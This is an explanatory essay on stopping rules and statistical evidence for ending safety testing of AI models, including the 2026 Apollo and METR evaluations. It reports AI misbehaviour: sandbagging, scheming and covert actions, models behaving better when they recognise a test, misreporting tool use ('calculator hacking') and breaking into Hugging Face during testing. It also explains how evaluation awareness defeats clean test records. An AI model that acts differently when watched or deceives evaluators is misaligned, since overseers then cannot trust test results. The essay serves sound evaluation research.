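# Criteria for when safety testing of an AI model may end

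## What it means to finish testing an AI model

Companies that build large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour before putting them to wider use. This testing has no natural end, because testers can always try another prompt, give the model another tool, or spend another week looking. So before the planned release, someone has to decide from the results so far whether more testing is needed.

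*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that test results help developers decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should work on. The guide also warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Deciding that testing is finished therefore means judging both how much testing the developer did and how good the tests were.

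### Three meanings of "stopping"

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can break into a computer network. Testers build a practice network, let the model attack it 100 times, and then stop sampling because they think more runs of the same exercise would teach them little. This finishes one test, but tests on biology or deception may remain. The test campaign ends only when the developer closes the whole programme. Even then, nobody may do anything with the model until sign-off, the recorded decision that testing is sufficient and the next step may begin.

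These are easy to confuse with one another. A developer who collects a large sample on the network exercise learns nothing from it about a biology test that nobody ran. A campaign can also end with alarming results, in which case the developer should close it but refuse sign-off.

How much testing is enough also depends on the next step, which may be further training, use inside the company or public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal and external stages, with a safety review before a model advances. During research, the company relies on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. As access widens, it relies more on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend.

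Approving a model only before public release would be too late to prevent some harms. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, traces pre-release testing to products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer. An AI model can do damage while still in the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test, as reported in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

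### The working vocabulary

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, or of how it tends to behave. Putting a set of virology troubleshooting questions to a model and comparing its score with that of medical professionals is an evaluation. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs actively try to make a model fail or cause harm. A red-teamer might present a romance scam, one innocent-looking question at a time, as an effort to find a widowed relative a financially secure partner. (The scenario is Anthropic's, as retold in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.)

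Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through prompting, tools or extra training. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it can only write text may solve it once testers give it a command line and several attempts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, ties how much elicitation is enough to what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources, in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers may be falling short of that standard. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that they don't test the versions that matter most, which are those specially trained for a dangerous task.

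A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, which may differ from the version finally used. If testers examine the version saved on 1 March but the company keeps training until 20 March and releases that version, the tested model will differ slightly from the released one. Some developers try to account for this by testing a nearby checkpoint and measuring how far later versions drift from it, but the Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

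A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared.

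A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch one for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer must show that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. To do so, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, using evaluations, expert consultation and red-team reports as evidence. The case holds only within a stated scope, and the developer must write a new one once outside improvements to the model exceed an agreed margin. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. The format is demanding, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full rigour as an aspiration.

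### Passing a test and finding nothing

Some tests set a task that a safe model should accomplish, such as guiding a suicidal user towards human help. If the model does this in 198 of 200 conversations, the testers have directly observed the good behaviour. They may still have measured the wrong thing. Business Standard notes that a model that refuses every question about self-harm would get a high refusal score without being any safer for the person asking. Even so, others can examine the recorded behaviour.

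Other tests search for something specific, such as an ability to plan an attack or a hidden tendency to deceive. If testers do not find it, the model may lack it, but the elicitation may have been poor or the experiment too small. The model may also have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), or its recognition that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) may have changed its behaviour. All of these produce the same negative result, which is why the Frontier Model Forum advises caution in interpreting negative findings, even from realistic simulations.

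When a test finds no danger, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to find a danger if there was one. Testers can estimate that likelihood. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes planting misbehaviour in a similar model and checking whether the test catches it. Finding nothing in the real model is much weaker evidence of safety if the test catches only two in ten planted faults than if it catches nine, though planted faults may be easier to spot than ones that arise in training. Redwood Research argues that current capability evaluations and trial audits do not strongly support AI companies' claims that their tests are reliable.

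*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which testers look for precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and the developer stops if they find any. This works only if the gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for testers to notice in time, which developers also assume when they interpret tests that find nothing. A series of tests with no observed failures can rule out only failure rates above a limit that depends on the number of trials.

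### Four kinds of stopping rule

A stopping rule defines when testing ends. Ideally the developer sets it before seeing the results, because a team that can stop whenever it likes can stop when the results happen to look good, or keep adjusting the test until they do.

The simplest rule is to end testing after a fixed period. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An outsider can check whether the period has passed without understanding the model, but cannot tell from the dates whether testers used the time well. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) treats a fixed period and a condition to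 fulfil as separate design choices.

Testing can end because the money, computing power or staff time runs out, even if nobody adopted that as a rule. Axios reports that the pace of development and soaring computing costs are putting pressure on the people who evaluate advanced models. Some of the most informative tests are also the most expensive. The Frontier Model Forum says that realistic simulations, such as trials comparing novices with and without a model's help, may not be feasible for every model. A budget limit reflects only what the developer was willing to spend.

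Under an evidence target, testing ends when the results reach a stated level. A developer might require 300 valid attacks on the practice network, or enough trials to show that novices using the model still perform well below experts. This is the only one of the four rules that directly ties the end of testing to what the testers have learned. Its weakness is that the target may be badly chosen, and fixing it in advance doesn't correct that. The Frontier Model Forum counts deciding what score represents a meaningful loss of protection among the hardest parts of the work.

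The remaining option is expert judgement, where qualified people read the results and decide. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Experts can consider a strange transcript that no score captures, but they can also change their standard without noticing. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's published test report for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model had not crossed the company's second biological threshold, but asks what higher number would have.

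Developers should probably combine these rules. A minimum wait gives testers time to work, and an evidence target then determines whether the wait may end.

### Three standards for a claim of completeness

There are at least three standards for judging a developer's claim that testing is complete. Under a good-faith standard, the claim stands if the decision-maker honestly believed the work was complete. Under a reasonableness standard, it stands if a competent person with the same information could have believed so. Under an objective-evidence standard, it stands only if evidence that others can check shows the work was complete, whatever anyone believed.

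A hypothetical case shows how the three standards differ. A developer's plan calls for 200 valid attacks on a practice network. The test lead sees 200 failed attacks in her summary, believes testing is finished and signs off. In fact, a software fault blocked the model's commands in 120 of the runs, and the summary listed those runs as ordinary failures. Her claim that testing is finished meets the good-faith standard because she believed it, and the reasonableness standard because nothing she saw pointed to a fault. It fails the objective-evidence standard because anyone who opens the raw logs can count only 80 valid runs.

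If an engineer had written to her that commands seemed to be going missing, and she sincerely believed the complaint was trivial, she would still pass on good faith. But a competent person would have checked the logs after reading that message, so she would also fail on reasonableness.

A test lead can fail the good-faith standard and pass the other two, so the standards don't simply run from lenient to strict. This happens when the lead thinks the testing is half done but signs anyway to meet the release date, while the logs show 200 sound runs and a finished plan. Passing the objective-evidence standard doesn't prove the model safe, because the developer may have completed an inadequate plan.

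The choice of standard determines what a developer must disclose. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. That omission hardly matters under a good-faith standard, but it may cause a developer to fail an objective-evidence standard unless someone outside the company can see the missing material. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces a partial remedy, in which a team from METR gets access similar to an employee's and publishes the results of its risk assessments. Outside evaluators can corroborate a developer's claims only if they see the underlying records.

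### Stopping too early and stopping too late

A developer that stops testing too early may release a dangerous model. The developer may lose money and reputation, but much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. An attacker might use the model to break into a company's network, or the model might help someone make a weapon that endangers the public.

A developer that stops testing too late holds back a model that was already safe enough, and bears most of the losses itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*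 predicts that customers will also wait longer for new products, and puts the extra computing load of the company's safety work at 20% during development.

Delay can even reduce safety. annawang allows an emergency exception to the proposed waiting period for when a harmful model is already doing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it. Still, the Frontier Model Forum judges that missing a harmful capability has greater consequences than running additional tests, and that seems right for severe harms.

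The person who signs off on the testing feels the consequences of delay immediately, while the harm from rushing is uncertain and falls mostly on strangers. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that without hard constraints, a company can easily reason its way to cutting the testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race. A developer may sincerely believe this reasoning.

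## What a test record without failures can prove

AdvBench is a public benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts that test whether a model will produce harmful output. A model that never fails on a benchmark of that size may still have a true failure rate above zero. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass all 520 about 95% of the time.

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because small trials of new treatments often end without any patient being harmed. They have a simple way to calculate how high the true rate of harm could still be.

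### The rule of three

Assume that the model fails on each prompt with the same probability p, and that what happens on one prompt has no bearing on the next. The chance of one safe reply is 1 − p, so the chance of n safe replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. At some failure rate a clean record would take too much luck to be believable, and by convention that point comes when the chance falls to 5%:

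(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for patients in a pilot study. Taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 3, because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Dividing by n gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication from a procedure, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

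For 520 clean prompts, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.577% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 0.574%, or one failure in 174 prompts. That is probably a weaker assurance than most people would take from "no failures observed". If users send the model a million comparable prompts, the clean record is compatible with more than 5,000 failures. The bound is inversely proportional to n, so lowering it to one in a million needs about three million clean trials.

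The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. To state such a chance, the tester must first specify how likely each failure rate seemed before the test (a prior), and the answer depends on that choice. After 520 prompts without a failure, a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives an expected failure rate of one in 522. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives one in 1,042, about half as high, although statisticians call both priors "noninformative". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that such priors can lead to conflicting recommendations, and recommends building real information into the prior instead. For an AI model, that information might be the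 failure rate of its predecessor.

### How far a clean record should move belief

A developer usually wants to know more than an upper bound: whether the model is acceptable or dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test record without failures helps answer that question. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics, which Kaur describes as elementary, is easy to check.

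Let pᵤ be the failure rate of an unsafe model and pₛ the rate of an acceptable one. An unsafe model produces a clean record with probability (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ and an acceptable model with probability (1 − pₛ)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

The developer then multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the developer has learned nothing from the test. If it is 0.1, the odds have fallen to a tenth of what they were.

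If the unsafe failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A developer who started at even odds would lower the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to about 44%. The same 520 prompts give much stronger evidence about a more common failure. With an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the developer's 50% falls to 7%. In this case, 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten.

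Solving for n gives the number of prompts each claim needs. For a target ratio τ, n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)], or roughly −ln τ/(pᵤ − pₛ) when both rates are small. The algebra and Kaur's figures are correct. The table gives the number of prompts a model must complete without a failure to support several claims, assuming that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Unsafe failure rate | 95% bound below this rate | Odds fall twofold | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold |
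|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A suite of that size can support every claim in the top row, but almost none of the claims in the rows below.

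Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can move the odds within a given testing budget. The ceiling also determines the rarest failure that a budget can address. With 100,000 trials, even a clean record cannot halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Halving is a modest goal, and a tenfold reduction with the same budget is possible only for failure rates of at least 4.6 in 100,000.

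Kaur presents this as an impossibility result, but the limit depends on how many trials a developer can run. A developer need not stop at 100,000, and the OpenAI study discussed below analysed about 1.3 million conversations. With that many independent trials, the lowest failure rate for which a clean record can halve the odds drops to about one in a million. That still doesn't cover rarer failures that could kill many people.

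Kaur says in the preprint that at a 1% failure rate, 520 clean prompts provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The calculation is right, but the comparison is odd because both results favour the acceptable rate. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected. It favours the acceptable rate by a factor of almost seven, compared with almost fourteen for the clean record. The comparison therefore shows only that no failures are better than one. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, the developer cares whether the model can produce the output at all. Kaur grants that a reproduced failure helps to answer that question, while a clean record is barely relevant to it.

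Kaur uses the relative harm of the two possible mistakes to decide how far the odds of an unsafe model must fall before testing may end. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the developer should release only after the odds of an unsafe model have fallen a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. A developer can write this stopping rule down before the test begins. To use it, the developer must also put a number on the harm, which outsiders can then dispute.

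### Better tests instead of bigger ones

The likelihood ratio depends on how differently safe and unsafe models behave under the test. A skilled tester can increase that difference and so learn more without running more prompts.

Imagine a red-team campaign that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break the model, the odds of an unsafe model fall ninefold, since the chance of surviving is 10% for an unsafe model and 90% for an acceptable one. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to achieve as much against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Now imagine a more aggressive campaign, which breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time. Its success rate looks more impressive, but five clean results from it are worth less than one from the other campaign. It breaks nearly everything, so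 surviving it is mostly luck. (These rates are Kaur's illustrations. Nobody measured them.)

A developer who wants to use this argument must therefore know how often the test catches a model known to have the dangerous ability, and how often it flags a model that is acceptable. Testers can measure the first rate on a deliberately altered model, much as Redwood Research proposes with planted misbehaviour. The second rate is harder to measure, because someone has to establish that the reference model is acceptable without relying on the test in question. Kaur says that developers almost never report even the first rate.

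### When the trials are not independent

All of these calculations treat each prompt as independent evidence, but prompts in real benchmarks are rarely independent. Benchmark writers tend to produce many variants of a few dozen templates. A model that refuses one request for a bomb recipe will probably refuse nine rewordings of it, so those ten refusals are weaker evidence than ten refusals of unrelated requests.

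Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in a family and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With families of ten and a mild correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 520 prompts count as about 274 and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

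A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because without any failures there is no way to see whether they come in clusters. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers three trials in young children that produced no adverse events from the treatment, so it calculates the bound under assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. Doing the same for 520 prompts in families of ten gives bounds of roughly 0.6%, 3.2% and 5.8%. A developer who reports only the lowest bound is implicitly assuming that failures are independent.

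Testers can also count the wrong unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2, which gave a harmful reply to 4 of 328 held-out prompts. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not say how many were harmful. It therefore omits the rate of harm per reply, which matters to users because they receive individual replies. The same mistake is easy to make in red teaming, where 100 messages from an expert count as one trial if the expert adapted each message to the model's last answer.

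### Looking at the results along the way

Suppose the record does contain failures, and a developer adds a safeguard and wants to show that it lowers the failure rate. The team tests the old and new versions in batches, checks after each batch whether the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and stops as soon as it is. If the safeguard does nothing, a single check would wrongly declare success 5% of the time, and each further check raises the overall risk of error. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts that risk at 14% for five checks and 19% for ten, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also gives 14% for five. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a reporting guideline, gives 19% for five, which is the cancer paper's figure for ten.) With unlimited checks the risk reaches 100%, so a team that keeps testing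 will eventually get a significant result even if the safeguard is useless.

Checking the results after every prompt doesn't raise the chance of reaching 520 clean ones, because a failure stays in an honest count, but restarting the count does. Suppose that the model fails, the developer patches it and reruns all 520 prompts, and the patches do nothing. At a true failure rate of 0.57%, each run has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance that at least one of five runs is clean is 23%. If the developer publishes only that run, readers will apply the rule of three to it and get a false bound.

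Teams can correct for repeated checks by planning them in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each. For five equally spaced checks, a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall error rate at 5%. *CONSORT 2025* says that researchers should specify such adjustments in the trial protocol. This approach works well when a team knows how many checks it will make, but AI developers often don't, because a release date may move or a new attack may appear during testing.

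Anytime-valid methods do away with the schedule. One can build such a test from Kaur's likelihood ratio by turning it upside down, so that it becomes a score in favour of the acceptable model. The score starts at 1. With an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, each safe reply multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each failure halves it. If the model really does fail 1% of the time, the average multiplier is

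0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Under Ville's inequality, that money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. So the developer can check the score after every reply and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that fails 1% of the time.

The test takes 595 prompts if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 138. If the developer instead sets the acceptable failure rate at zero, 299 prompts without a failure are enough, as in the rule of three, but a single failure permanently reduces the score to zero. The developer has to choose between these options before testing starts and then count every prompt, because no method can correct for omitted runs.

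### Stopping once the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released optstop, a tool that determines during an evaluation when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works. Evaluators typically repeat every item on a benchmark the same number of times, even when the model passes some items every time and others only sometimes. optstop keeps sampling where the results are uncertain and stops elsewhere.

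Either of two rules can end sampling early. Under the precision rule, sampling ends when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate, is narrow enough. The default is a 97% interval less than five percentage points wide. The stabilisation rule is a fallback for noisy results, and ends sampling once the interval has practically stopped shrinking. The estimate may still be imprecise at that point, but more of the same data would hardly improve it. If neither rule applies, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

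Pilditch tried this in nine settings, each with 200 items (198 in one case) repeated ten times. All the planned trials ran, and the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and by 81% on average. The shortened runs gave nearly the same scores as the full ones, differing by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

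These savings are impressive for measuring how good a model is at something, but we can learn very little from them about searches for rare dangers, because the lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping is most dangerous when a model succeeds only rarely, since a single success may be what the test is meant to find. A model that breaks into a secure network once in 500 attempts can do something that a model that never succeeds cannot, though their scores are almost identical.

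When estimated success falls below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before applying the precision rule, which makes stopping much harder. Pilditch tested this safeguard on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate, but with it the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

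That encouraging result may not hold for the released version, which activates the safeguard only when estimated success is below 1%, whereas the test used a threshold of 10%. If the tool applies this trigger to the same estimate, a run with an estimate of 2.7% would not activate the safeguard. The underlying statistical model also does not allow an item's success rate to fall below 0.25%. In Pilditch's simulations, the model's intervals never contained the true value when that value was exactly zero. For a failure that matters even at a rate of one in a million, a developer should not use optstop to decide that testing is finished. Optstop can still save computing time on easy measurements, which the developer can then spend on the harder search for rare failures. It also records the reason for every stop, so others can check the decision.

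### Testing on real conversations

A benchmark can be large, independent and honestly counted, and still consist of prompts that no user would send. As Kaur formally argues, a clean record on one set of prompts places no limit on failures over a different set, unless the tester can argue that the two are alike. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the queries. This difference matters a great deal for predicting what ordinary users will see, though Kaur notes that it may not matter for a benchmark meant to imitate attackers.

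OpenAI has tried to close this gap by testing new models on old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a real ChatGPT conversation, with identifying details removed, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, then check the forecast by grading real traffic in the same way. The study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series.

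Among the kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that earlier models failed on, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the method right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with a baseline that assumes each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. It was more useful for the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, beating the baseline in 8 of them. This comparison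 is probably more relevant because developers mostly worry about change, but 11 categories is a small sample.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An underestimate like this would falsely reassure a developer. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think better engineering can remove. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

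The study also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour that were not on its list and found none in real GPT-5.4 traffic. For about 700,000 sampled conversations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 233,000. Williams and colleagues claim only about one in 35,000, because they assume that their audit notices a new problem only after it has appeared at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten such problems. This is the right way to report a search that found nothing, because it accounts for the detector's weakness. It still assumes that the audit never misses a problem that appears ten times or more.

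Another advantage of real conversations is that they look much less like tests to the model. But simulations based on them can still easily miss very rare failures. By the rule's arithmetic, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Outsiders also lack OpenAI's private logs. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of older chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough for an outsider to notice if a developer's claimed rates were far off.

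### What the count leaves out

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers that when a study reports no harm, they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients. A trial that never tests anyone's liver will find no liver damage, however many people it enrols.

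A record without failures applies only to the kinds of cases tested, and a larger sample of the same kinds does not change that. The OpenAI simulation left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from its coding product Codex, so its main forecasts do not cover them. Old conversations also contain no requests that rely on abilities that only the new model has. AdvBench consists of written prompts, and a model could refuse all 520 of them and still attack a computer network once someone gives it the tools. The upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate would hold only for prompts like those in AdvBench.

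## Two evaluations that ended without an answer

Calculations based on clean test records assume that a model behaves in tests much as it would elsewhere, and that testers can tell a success from a failure. In 2026, two outside evaluators found that they could not rely on these assumptions. Apollo Research declined to assess whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. METR got three very different results from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

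### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It released the model on 5 February, so Apollo had at most twelve days for testing before then.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for the model, includes a summary co-written by Apollo Research. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but it "observed high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", for which the summary gives no rate. Apollo believed that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and that developing them would take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and according to the summary, the testing should not count as evidence for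 or against the model's alignment. *Scheming research*, Apollo's page listing its assessments, reports only that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment".

Apollo could truthfully have reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, and many readers would have been reassured. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, complains that Anthropic reduced the outcome to a procedural footnote. That seems unfair as a criticism of Anthropic's disclosure, since Anthropic gave the episode its own subsection and called the results inconclusive. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of the decision to release the model without the assessment.

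AISI also tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but it was better than both at recognising tests. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned testing much more often in Apollo's evaluation, which may be because Apollo used different scenarios. AISI warned in publishing its result that the model might behave differently when given a real opportunity for sabotage.

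Apollo doesn't seem to have a fixed level of test awareness at which it gives up on an evaluation. It reported findings on Meta's Muse Spark even though that model had the highest rate of awareness it had yet observed. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Apollo also assessed a GPT-5.5 checkpoint that said it was being tested in 43% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 16%. It found no evidence of substantially higher risk in those two models than in the baseline models. Such a comparison works best if the models recognise tests about equally often and react in the same way when they do.

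### How recognising a test weakens a clean record

A clean result from the hypothetical red-team campaign, which breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10%, lowered the odds that the model was unsafe ninefold. If the unsafe model recognises the campaign as a test 80% of the time, and behaves perfectly whenever it does, the campaign breaks it only 18% of the time. The unsafe model then passes 82% of the time and the acceptable one 90%, so a clean result lowers the odds by only 9%. Repeating the campaign may not help, because the model will probably recognise it again from the same clues.

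Bad behaviour in a test usually remains informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo found that a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed, but also found strong evaluation awareness. However, such awareness can cause false alarms as well as false reassurance. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may misbehave precisely because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

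To measure the effect, researchers need to change what the model thinks about its situation and see whether it acts differently. Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

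The o3 result is strong evidence that awareness can change behaviour, because the effect appeared in both directions. Someone who saw only the 13.2% would have underestimated the rate for an unsuspecting model by almost half. The percentages don't apply to other models or to ordinary use, since Apollo's scenarios were deliberate stress tests. Edited reasoning may also affect a model in ways unrelated to suspicion.

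Anthropic tried a different intervention on Opus 4.6. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and subtracted one recording from the other. They derived four patterns this way and suppressed them during automated audits. One had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. The model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of the unaltered Opus 4.5 but stayed below the unaltered Sonnet 4.5's.

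In scenarios about blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever pattern the researchers suppressed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the experiment can't show what the model would do if it believed the scenario was real. In the blackmail scenario, the intervention almost eliminated the model's remarks about testing, but Anthropic still found fairly high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation for the rise in misuse. Wondering about tests may be part of how the model spots a suspicious request, in which case it would do the same with real users.

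Apollo's decision depended on what the model said, which is a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers to prompts from an honesty test showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The classifier may partly have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. Even so, an evaluator who relies on a model to say it suspects a test will miss many cases.

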